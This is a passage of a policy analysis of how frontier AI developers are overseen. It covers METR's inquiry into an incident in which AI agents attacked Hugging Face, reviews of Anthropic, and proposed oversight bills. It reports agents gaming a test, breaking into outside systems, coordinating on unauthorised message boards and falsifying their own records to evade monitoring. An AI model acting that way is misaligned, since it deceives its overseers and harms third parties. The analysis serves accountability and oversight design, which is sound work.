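- Money: no payment, but free computing credits, of which they used about $400,000.
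- Models: no access to the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents.
- Publication: OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry.

The investigators still told the public a good deal that OpenAI had not. The company had already disclosed that the agents worked together through an improvised message board, and the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used it and about 700 of those had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the attack was far larger than people had believed, contrasting the 700 with "one or two agents".

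They also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. OpenAI had first reported that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In fact, the agents could already produce the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass off their cheating as honest work.

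These findings concern the agents more than the company. The agreed terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI itself made the most damaging admissions, in a separate report published the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company's monitoring failed to alert its staff and that OpenAI conceded some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

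An outage on 4 July led OpenAI to open a security investigation and pause some of its tests. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the agents set up their main message board the next day.

### How much of the evidence the investigators saw

At first, OpenAI chose the evidence. During the first visit, it supplied about 280 transcripts that it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript records what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down.

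The investigators then tested how complete this set was. They drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts (some of which they already had), chosen by a simpler and broader search. This time they could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the set covered a little over 90 per cent of activity on the board.

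Few overseers measure what share of the evidence they have seen, but in this case seeing more of it changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. They eventually found this in at least 96 transcripts. If they had written their report after the planned two days, they would have missed it.

OpenAI did not have to supply the extra transcripts. On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data but offered to publish without it, provided they could describe the gap. OpenAI first accepted that offer, then collected the data anyway. It may have wanted a better report. But a published statement that most of the evidence was missing would also have been embarrassing, so the investigators' right to describe the gap may have put pressure on OpenAI to supply the data, somewhat as a subpoena would.

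On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published its own account of what a full investigation needs. The Decoder's summary of that account can be compared with the agreed terms.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, but not the main model |
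| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody could rerun the model to see whether it would do the same thing.

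The missing access limited what the investigators could conclude. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish three levels of access. A white-box investigator can examine the model's internal workings and training data. A grey-box investigator has logs and other records of the model in use, and a black-box investigator sees only its inputs and outputs. In their scheme, grey-box access supports a partial reconstruction of events, but a reliable account of the cause needs white-box access.

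The inquiry at OpenAI was mostly grey-box, so the investigators could establish what the agents did but not how they became willing to do it. OpenAI's own report offered a partial explanation. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the company found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. The investigators had no way to check these findings.

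The investigators were also short of time, and many of the transcripts were millions of words long, so they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. In one case the model failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but said they might not have noticed if it had lied.

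### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics replied that nobody should call such an inquiry independent. OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates, agreed on the questions with them and could redact the result. It could take credit for letting outsiders in, and if it disliked their report, it could choose not to invite them back.

The investigators conceded that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that knowing this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. Members of an ethics council face the same pressure when an objection might get the council closed.

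The investigators also stated that, except where the report said otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to those conclusions. The redactions they disclosed include details of how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had more than 100. The company commented on successive drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

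Under the scoring rule for the ten oversight bodies, the inquiry would score 2 out of 5, the same as the revised Columbia board. OpenAI chose METR but not its staff (½), could have ended the visits at any time (0), and supplied the computing but did not pay the salaries (½). It gave access voluntarily (½) and could redact the report but not write it (½).

The inquiry fell far short of an NTSB investigation, as critics say, but calling it liability cover is too strong. OpenAI gained some credit just for inviting outsiders, yet the report made the incident look much larger than before. The better criticism is that the inquiry's questions left out two facts that were public. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to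 compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Bills that would make such inquiries compulsory could take the choice of questions away from the company.

### The terms of METR's other reviews

METR has reviewed several frontier AI developers, and its terms have varied a good deal within one year.

| | *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | OpenAI inquiry, August | Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, 20 October | Assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic, 5 November |
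|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Four companies' best internal models and much non-public information | Transcripts, messages and interviews | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Private risk report and extensive other data |
| Power to stop publication | None over the joint report, but a company could withdraw silently | None in the published terms | Veto | None in the published terms |
| Power to redact | Any non-public information about the company | Any non-public information | Any part of the review | Any non-public information |
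| Redactions made | Some supporting details | Some quotations and training details | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down.

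Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without the public finding out. If the company with the worst safeguards had left, readers would have seen only the companies with better safeguards. METR had to mention only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies made it slower to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

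A stricter offer might have attracted no companies, since the four that took part had no duty to do so. METR also got more access and editorial freedom than in its earlier work. But because companies could leave silently, it is impossible to tell whether the four are typical even of those that joined.

The October review concerned a report in which Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.) Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the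 reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review but chose not to. One published critical review is weak evidence that the veto is harmless, because the public would not see a review that Anthropic blocked. METR's criticism has also led to changes. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways the updated review anticipated.

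In November METR had much more access, but it was far more restricted in what it could publish. It had examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence to keep confidential information from helping other developers.

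That is a serious reason, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could help a competitor. But it leaves readers with a verdict they can't check. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, warned about this in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the science of AI risk is too immature for outsiders to certify a company's claims the way an auditor certifies accounts. Without settled methods, other researchers need to see the evidence to judge whether the reviewer read it correctly. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and describe the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

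### Reviewers inside Anthropic

Preparing for an outside review can uncover a problem before the reviewers have read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real companies' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it.

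Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as about 40 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The staff also knew what the four incidents looked like when they designed the search. In the same September post, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement for an outside inquiry.

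In October Anthropic went further and gave METR staff access close to that of its own employees. Six people from METR received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It also states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

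The publication terms are better than those of the earlier reviews. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But under the terms of the assessment that METR published three weeks later, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, perhaps because the two sides had agreed those terms earlier.

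Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

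Money is a weaker objection. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can hire more people and does not need Anthropic's fees. METR pays its evaluators' salaries, much as a commission pays the inspectors stationed at nuclear plants. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can send the evaluators home, which a nuclear plant can't do to its inspectors, and a larger METR would not change that.

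### AVERI and the question of payment

METR avoids conflicts of interest by refusing fees, but donations may not cover regular audits of a whole industry. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI and Axon's ethics board, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which has proposed other ways to fund these audits.

AVERI takes no cash from frontier AI developers or their executives, but it accepts computing credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MINT reports that Brundage has suggested a common fund paid for by the industry, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". That is close to the Gujarat reform, but assigning auditors at random would be harder with AI because few organisations can do the work. If only three auditors are qualified, a company could still learn which is lenient and lobby for that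 one.

AVERI has also tried to keep both the test questions and the model secret during an evaluation. An evaluator who tests a model through the company's service has to send the company the questions, and the company could then train the model on them. The company will not hand over the model either. In a pilot in the summer of 2026, AVERI and Google agreed on the software in advance. The encrypted questions and the model then went into a protected part of a Google computer, where neither side could read the other's material. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

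This makes it much harder for a company to prepare for the test, which was a weakness of the FBI's internal checks on its surveillance applications. But the pilot used one of Google's smaller and older models, AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and Google's own services helped verify that the system was secure. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, and the public received a description of the method but no safety score. The pilot successfully tested equipment for auditors, but it did not settle whether audit results should be published.

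### Governing bodies inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI also have permanent bodies that are supposed to put safety ahead of commercial pressure. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees, elects a majority of the company's board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviews major models before release. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

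| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors | The Foundation's board |
| Who can amend or abolish it | Trustees together with the board or shareholders; a large enough majority of shareholders can act without the trustees | The Foundation's board, within commitments OpenAI made to two state attorneys general |
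| What it may see | Advance notice of certain major company decisions | Safety evaluations of major models, as company leaders present them |
| Main power | Electing most of the directors | Delaying or stopping a release |
| Published findings about the company | Apparently none | General recommendations in 2024, but apparently no finding of a specific fault |

The Trust's power to appoint directors is well protected. Trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, according to Fortune's October 2026 account of the company's filing to go public, and their power over the board has no end date. That is more security than Google's or Axon's council had. But the terms for changing the Trust, which Anthropic described in 2023, give shareholders a way to bypass the trustees. The founders will also control just over half of the votes on almost everything except the election of those directors.

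The Trust's main weakness as an overseer is that it does not investigate. It may improve oversight by choosing good directors, since directors can demand documents and dismiss the chief executive. But if the directors learn of a serious problem, nothing in the Trust's published terms requires them or the trustees to tell the public.

OpenAI's committee has the more direct power to halt a release. The company set it up in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it independent of management and put Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, in charge. When OpenAI restructured its business in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that the committee would keep its power to halt releases. Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not on the company's,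 though he may observe the company's board meetings.

On paper the committee resembles an IRB. It can refuse approval, but it relies largely on what the people seeking approval tell it, and it has no duty to publish its decisions. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever stopped a release or demanded changes. He declined to say, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

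## Proposed public bodies for AI oversight

Zico Kolter could decline to say whether OpenAI's safety committee had ever stopped a release, because nobody who asked had the power to make him answer. A public body with subpoena power could compel an answer. Congress had not created such a body for AI by early December 2026, but its members had proposed investigation boards, compulsory audits, licences and resident government inspectors.

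The Hugging Face intrusion is a convenient test of these designs because so much about it is public. An oversight body would first have needed the authority to investigate it. It would then have wanted evidence that the three outside investigators did not get: records from before 26 June and after 13 July, the training data, the managers' reasons for restarting tests on 7 July, and the main model, which OpenAI had encrypted.

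### Reporting rules already in force

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, known as SB 53, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The statute lists four kinds:

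- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
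- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not reach this threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The intrusion arguably fits the fourth kind, since some agents falsified their own records and OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert its staff. But a lawyer could reply that none of this made a mass-casualty event more likely.

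Aviation law has a much lower threshold. The NTSB investigated when the door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines jet, even though nobody died, because the next panel might have hit someone or brought the aircraft down. Under a rule like California's, Boeing might have had nothing to report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI policy well beyond the state, so other legislatures may copy the threshold.

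OpenAI did notify the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from these companies, evaluate their models, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

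A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a formal alert. The panel can't demand anything from the company directly. To check its suspicion, it has to ask the Commission to request information from the company, and the Commission can refuse.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, the Commission could have asked OpenAI for the transcripts and for its internal investigation. Its right to access the main model is less certain, because the Act mostly concerns models that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI had not released this one. GovAI also points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident or require developers to share the lessons with one another. The Commission may investigate when it is notified of an incident, but it can also take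 no action.

### Senator Markey's investigation board

The closest American proposal to an accident board is the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, which Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, introduced in September 2026. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a five-member board. The president would choose the members, subject to the Senate's approval, and each would serve five years. One party could hold at most three of the seats. The board would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts, and could subpoena witnesses. It would work separately from regulators and would not assign fault or liability.

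Nearly all of this proposal copies the NTSB. The Cyber Safety Review Board lacked the staff and subpoena power proposed here. Markey objects that companies with "little incentive to disclose their failures" now control what the public learns about them.

The board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. That remit might not cover an attack on Hugging Face, a private company that hosts AI models. The board could argue that it has jurisdiction because it would also study weaknesses in the AI supply chain, and many developers get their models and data from Hugging Face. It could also argue that Hugging Face is critical infrastructure, since the federal government counts information technology among its critical sectors. But OpenAI could dispute either argument in court. Transocean lost a similar dispute over its drilling rig, but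 only after years of delay.

A second OpenAI incident fits the remit even less well because it involved a system belonging to the Australian government, not the American one. In June 2026 the company's agents breached a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. OpenAI learned of this in August. According to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the company told his government on 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox.

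If the board did have jurisdiction, it could have obtained far more than the investigators OpenAI invited did. It could have demanded records going back to the first unauthorised message boards in May and questioned the managers who approved the restart. It could also have ordered OpenAI to hand over the encrypted model, though it would have needed suitable computers and staff to run it safely.

Some of the board's independence would depend on custom, whatever the statute provided. A district court held in October that NTSB members wield executive power and therefore, under *Slaughter*, have no protection from dismissal. A clause limiting removal from a board with the same structure and similar powers would probably fail too. The five-year terms would limit how long members could serve but do little to prevent earlier dismissal.

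The NTSB can send recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation, who has to reply. No federal agency regulates AI developers as the FAA regulates airlines, so Markey's board would send its recommendations mostly to the companies. Congress could require the companies to accept or refuse each recommendation in writing, with reasons, which might be a simple improvement.

### Two other review boards

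In November 2026, after a series of technology outages, members of both parties proposed another board for cyber and AI incidents. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers also want safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use, and closer coordination between technology providers and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. Support from both parties gives the proposal a political advantage over Markey's bill. An outage is also easier to define than a loss of control over an AI system, because customers notice it at once. Hugging Face had evidence of a break-in, but could not have known from that evidence alone how the agents had organised it.

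Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would place an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. The board would work out how to test for dangerous capabilities and develop best practices, such as a standard format for the documents in which companies describe their models, but it would have no duty to investigate.

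Several officials, including the Treasury Secretary and the directors of NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA), would pick members. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, some of them affiliated with AI developers. Members could serve up to two terms of up to three years each. They would publicly disclose their financial ties and stay out of votes that would directly benefit their employers.

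The removal clause names one ground, a breach of the conflict-of-interest policy, but another part of the bill gives the Commerce Secretary a second way to remove new members. Within 60 days of a member's first appointment, the Secretary must decide whether to restrict that person's access to classified information, and a restricted member must leave the board. A Secretary who disliked another official's choice could therefore remove that person at the start without proving misconduct.

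Other parts of Warner's bill come closer to oversight. A developer would have to give an NSA centre access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A developer that failed to do so would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access before facing fines starting at $100,000 a day. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was not on the market, so this rule would not have applied to it.

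Warner's bill would also set up a system for reporting AI incidents. It defines a safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk of AI endangering life, health, property or the environment. The intrusion would very probably count, and so would many events that fall short of California's threshold. But reporting would be voluntary, so OpenAI could have reported the intrusion but would not have had to. Hugging Face could also have reported it.

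The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest companies to report serious safety incidents. *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, from Lieu's office, gives the thresholds as at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI and models that used at least $100 million of computing. Companies would also have to be able to shut down or slow their most advanced models, and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Penalties that large would have given OpenAI good reason to report the intrusion to the government, which would still need someone to investigate it.

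### Who would choose and pay the auditors

The FRONTIER Act relies on independent auditors. It began as part of a long discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who introduced it with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that developers' duties would vary with their size and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. The July version would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model in some circumstances, and would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits and incident reporting, according to FAI, a think tank.

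Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

Judging by the evidence on auditors in other fields, the most important detail is who picks and pays them. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have licensed the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors but does much less to prevent leniency. Before the reform in Gujarat, the regulator could already disqualify dishonest auditors, yet the auditors hired by factories still left most violations out of their reports.

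Some supporters of FRONTIER want the auditors to compete. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, called for a "competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes. Competition for clients was the problem in Gujarat, so his proposal depends heavily on holding verifiers accountable for those outcomes. A verifier that has to pay when a model it approved does serious damage has a financial reason not to be lenient.

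But disasters may be too rare to discipline careless verifiers in time. Suppose one in 50 wrongly approved models causes a disaster traceable to the approval. A verifier could wrongly approve 34 models and still have an even chance of a clean record (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.5). Repeat checks by a second team would expose the verifier's carelessness much sooner.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay them, provided the payment is "not contingent on the evaluations' results". This rule would stop a developer from tying an evaluator's fee to a favourable result, but not from hiring a different evaluator after an unfavourable one. A factory in Gujarat could press for low readings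 in the same way, since it could hire someone else the next year.

Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government could then block the model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly not have qualified. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thinks it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft's contents as sensible policies that the company had advocated since June.

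The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If developers hire their own auditors, the industry will start with the same arrangement as commercial IRBs, and companies and auditors will both have a reason to defend it.

### Approval before release

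Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get government approval before releasing one, much as researchers need an IRB's approval before starting a study. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalising the Trump administration's current practice. Independent verification organisations would test the models.

Refusing approval is the strongest power in any of these bills, but the record of IRBs suggests that reviewers would depend on what the developer submitted and that a mistaken approval would stay hidden until something went wrong. Testing the model itself is considerably better than reading a plan, but some models now recognise tests and may behave better in them, which drugs and surgical devices can't do.

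A release licence would also have come too late for the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents attacked during OpenAI's own tests, before anyone outside the company had access to the main model. A review closer to an IRB's would take place before the developer first let a model act on its own with a possible route to the internet, which could be months before release.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test AI models. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a computing threshold would have to participate and submit their models before putting them on the market. The department runs nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has experience guarding secrets. The bill has the same gap as MONITOR if developers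 can test and use a model internally before submitting it.

### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Don Beyer (Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (Republican), announced an outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the bill was still a discussion draft in early December. The evaluators would test models before a company deployed them to customers or its own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew.

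Like inspectors general, the evaluators would work inside the organisation they examine. But while an inspector general is part of the agency, the evaluators would work for the government, like the inspectors stationed at nuclear plants, so the company could not remove them.

On-site evaluators might have been able to affect the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening. Before OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, an evaluator could have asked what the company's security investigation three days earlier had found. This advantage is easy to exaggerate, since OpenAI's own employees did not realise for about a week that their agents had attacked Hugging Face. The evaluator would also have needed a right to be there, and a company could argue that running a model in a test does not count as deploying it internally. The final bill should state explicitly whether it does.

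Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also proposed embedded evaluators with a right to publish their findings. Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside the companies "one of the most promising suggestions" and wanted the law to require them everywhere. The right to publish could matter more here than for an ordinary auditor. Evaluators who share offices with engineers for years may grow reluctant to embarrass them, and a regulator that has already approved a model may not want to hear that it is dangerous. If the evaluators can publish, neither the company nor the regulator can ignore a reported problem without the public knowing about it.

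### The proposals scored

The table uses the scoring rule from the comparison of ten oversight bodies, so a higher total means less control by the developer. A range means that the sponsors or a regulator could still decide a point either way.

| Proposed or existing body | Appointment | Closure | Money | Access | Publication | Total | Would it have examined the Hugging Face intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
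| Markey's board | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½–1 | 4½–5 | Perhaps, as a supply-chain case |
| Warner's AI Risk Board | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½–1 | 3½–4 | No |
| Auditors under FRONTIER or MONITOR | ½–1 | 1 | 0–1 | ½–1 | ½–1 | 2½–5 | Not until the next audit or application |
| Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½–1 | 4½–5 | Yes, if a test counts as internal deployment |
| EU AI Office | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 4½ | It could have, after OpenAI's notification |
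| EU scientific panel | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 4 | It could have sent an alert |

Most of the totals are high because any body that Congress creates and funds automatically gets 3 points that Google's council did not. Warner's board scores at least 3½ even though it has no duty to investigate anything, because the score measures independence from the developer, not whether a body is responsible for dealing with the problem.

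Jurisdiction therefore needs separate attention:

overall detection rate = share of problems within the remit × detection rate within it

Suppose Markey's board would find 72 per cent of the problems in the incidents it examined, but only a quarter of all problems arose in incidents within its remit. It would then find 18 per cent of all problems. If Congress extended the remit to every serious incident at a frontier developer, the board would find 72 per cent, provided it had enough staff for the extra work. No realistic gain in independence or subpoena power would increase the share as much.

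### Near misses, records and safe harbours

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that reporting laws cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses. Any that were serious enough would require an independent investigation. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion and let outsiders examine it.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. If a fault leads to 20 harmless escapes for every damaging one, investigators who wait for damage will on average miss 20 chances to find it. But if every trivial sandbox error produced a report, an AI agency could receive more reports than it can review and end up like the HHS office that registered IRBs without checking their forms.

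The brief also recommends that developers be able to trace agents' actions more reliably, and that the law specify which data developers must preserve. Both recommendations respond to failures in the OpenAI inquiry, where investigators could not at first trace most of the messages about the attack, and some agents had falsified their records. So a preservation rule for AI should require developers to keep logs where the agents can't reach them.

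Cost is a poor reason to refuse to preserve text records. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the inquiry averaged 5 million words each, they would take up about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Preserving the model and the software around it is harder, and a company that keeps a dangerous model for investigators also has to guard it. Ordinary customers' logs raise privacy problems that logs from test runs don't.

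GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. A safe harbour would spare a company some penalties for what it discloses. Pilots get the same bargain when they report to NASA's confidential system. A safe harbour could become a way to avoid liability if a company only had to file a form to get it. It is easier to defend if the company loses the protection for leaving out important facts, and if victims can still sue and obtain the underlying records.

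The SAFE AI Act seems to take the opposite approach by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, but the two approaches may be compatible. In the earlier model of liability cover, one company lost $6 million by finding a defect. It would have borne only $4 million of the $40 million of harm (*S*), but a record of the defect exposed it to $10 million (*K*).

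If the law made the company pay for all the harm whether or not it had known of the danger, *S* would be $40 million. A record of what it knew would add less to the victims' case, so *K* might fall to perhaps $2 million. The same discovery would then be worth $38 million to the company. This argument requires liability without proof of fault. It also requires that victims can tell whose agent harmed them, which is another reason for GovAI's point about tracing. The argument fails for a disaster so large that the company could not pay for the harm.

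GovAI's last recommendation is that developers must plan how to fix what went wrong, that someone should check that they do, and that the lessons should reach the whole industry. An accident board can publish a warning to every airline that flies the same aircraft. AI developers use similar training methods, so a fault in one company's method may already exist in another's.

### Political control

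The 2025 dismissals of inspectors general and Cyber Safety Review Board members are the best argument against relying on a federal body. Under FRONTIER, MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act, the new regulator would sit in the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss at will. An administration could tell the evaluators to rush their work to help a favoured company, or it could delay the model of a company that had criticised it.

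This danger grows with the body's powers. A board that can only investigate can do limited harm to a company it dislikes, but a licensing office can block the company's main product. That is a reason to keep investigation and licensing separate, as Congress did when it moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation.

Private evaluators are outside the president's control but depend on the developer, so relying only on them or only on a government investigator is risky. If a developer faces a government investigator, private evaluators with a right to publish, and state regulators, then the developer or a president would have to influence all of them to keep a problem hidden. This is also a reason to leave state laws in force, though a company would then have to satisfy several overseers with different forms and deadlines.

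### Secrets and scarce experts

The Washington Examiner reported that NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the June draft of the FRONTIER legislation over trade secrets. The concern is reasonable because a developer's training methods may be worth billions, and each outsider who knows them is another person a foreign spy could approach. Model weights are even more sensitive because a thief who copies them has the whole product. Warner's bill would give the NSA access to every developer's weights.

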